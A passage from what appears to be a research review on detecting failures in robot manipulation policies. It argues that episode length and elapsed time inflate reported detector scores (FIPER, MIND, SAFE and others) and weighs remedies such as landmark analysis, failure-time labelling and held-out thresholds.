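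At a quarter of the maximum length, FIPER's balanced accuracy falls to 0.547 on sorting, 0.601 on stacking and 0.533 on PushT. The first two are better than chance, but the PushT figure may not be. The embedding score alone, RND-OE, does at least as well as the full detector on sorting (0.575) and stacking (0.650). The embeddings therefore contain a little early evidence of failure that elapsed time can't explain.

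Other signals become more useful later in an episode. In the GR00T experiment, a simple image-novelty score had an AUROC of 0.73 among rollouts still running at a quarter of the time limit and 0.76 at half. In the harder test by Li, Tan and colleagues, chunk agreement and the noisy-activation score reached 0.70 to 0.79 from about the twelfth policy call onward.

The rollouts still running at a late landmark aren't typical, however. At three quarters of the maximum length on PushT, all 198 failures are still running, but only 13 of the 102 successes are. Those 13 are the slowest successes, and some may have come close to failing. On the real chair task, only four successes are left at the first quarter, too few for a useful estimate.

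A landmark also doesn't show whether images add anything to simpler signals. Li and colleagues tested this on 1,248 further GR00T rollouts, fixing all detectors in advance. A classifier that used the task, elapsed time, robot state and past actions had an AUROC of 0.772 at a quarter of the time limit. Adding image novelty raised it to 0.775, well short of the 0.02 gain they had set as the minimum for practical usefulness. The image features came from a general-purpose classifier, so the policy's own embeddings might add more.

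### Scoring alarms against the start of a failure

Annotating when each failure occurs is another way to address the problem. The early-detection score that Podolinsky and colleagues used for VLA-TuG gives no credit for alarms raised after the failure, so a detector that only counts timesteps gains nothing by raising an alarm once the successful episodes have ended.

MIND shows how much the time after a failure can affect detection results. In its simulated OpenVLA data, 64 to 66% of the frames in failed rollouts show the failure, compared with 9 to 14% on the real robot. MIND's AUROC was also much higher in simulation than on the robot, where it was 0.70 and 0.60. The small number of robot tests probably isn't the main reason for this gap, because the median AUROC was still 0.86 to 1.00 when Ahmed and colleagues reduced the OpenVLA data to the same number of attempts. The simulated results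 therefore seem to depend heavily on recognising failures that have already begun.

MIND still measures more than elapsed time. It raised its alarm 10 to 28 steps after the failure began, while a rule that triggers once an attempt has lasted longer than 95% of successful ones took 49 to 158 steps.

The failure time can depend on elapsed time, though. Ahmed and colleagues place it at the last dropped object or at a deadline, whichever comes first. The deadline is the step by which 90% of successful attempts had reached the stage that the failed attempt never reaches. If a robot is merely slow, a detector that tracks elapsed time could match this deadline quite well. Having people label the failure time avoids this rule, but they may disagree about when a failure began.

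### Held-out settings and the cost of an alarm

None of these remedies corrects for settings chosen on the test rollouts. Li and colleagues chose FIPER's window and threshold rule on one half of the test rollouts and scored them on the other. Time-weighted accuracy, the measure that best resists the step counter, fell by 0.04 on average and by 0.15 on the pretzel task, while balanced accuracy barely changed.

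*RESCUE* instead tests whether acting on an alarm saves time. It assumes that each alarm stops the attempt and restarts the task, and it gives a restart the same weight as ten typical successful attempts. Even a detector that flagged every OpenVLA-OFT failure immediately would then save time only if it raised false alarms on fewer than about 3% of successes. The monitor for a barely moving hand flagged 7% of successes, and using it added the equivalent of 0.084 restarts per completed task compared with never intervening. Stopping every attempt at step 168 added 0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero. The figures depend on the weight given to a restart, but the monitor still did worse when Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues cut that weight to a fifth relative to the robot's time.

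### Which earlier results this affects

Episode length most clearly undermines FIPER's balanced accuracies and any ranking of detectors based on them. On the sorting task, comparing five detectors and the counter gives 15 pairs, and 14 of them switch order when scored at the quarter landmark instead of on whole rollouts. The order of the five detectors without the counter is too uncertain to say which is best.

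The balanced accuracies of Hide-and-Seek and ReAP on LIBERO also count an alarm at any point in a failed rollout as a detection. If their successful rollouts stopped early, as is usual on LIBERO, a detector that only counts steps could probably score well there too. ReAP's time-weighted results are less vulnerable to this problem. ActProbe's restriction to the first quarter of each rollout does not prevent it, because that quarter is longer in longer rollouts. The detection-time area from *VLA-FAIL* does not fully prevent it either, since an alarm at a fixed step still did better than chance on that metric in three of *RESCUE*'s four evaluation sets.

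Xu and colleagues released code but no rollouts, so the size of the effect in their comparison is unknown. Their STAC results with the original threshold look suspicious because the alarms came so late.

The truncation makes the AUROCs in *SAFE* more reliable, although pooling tasks may still inflate the simulated ones. Its real-robot tests also had as many successes as failures for each task, so the modest AUROC of 0.64 for the MLP on unseen tasks remains credible. Episode length also doesn't affect the early-detection scores of Podolinsky and colleagues, including the poor results on new skills, or Park and colleagues' experiment on choosing between action chunks.
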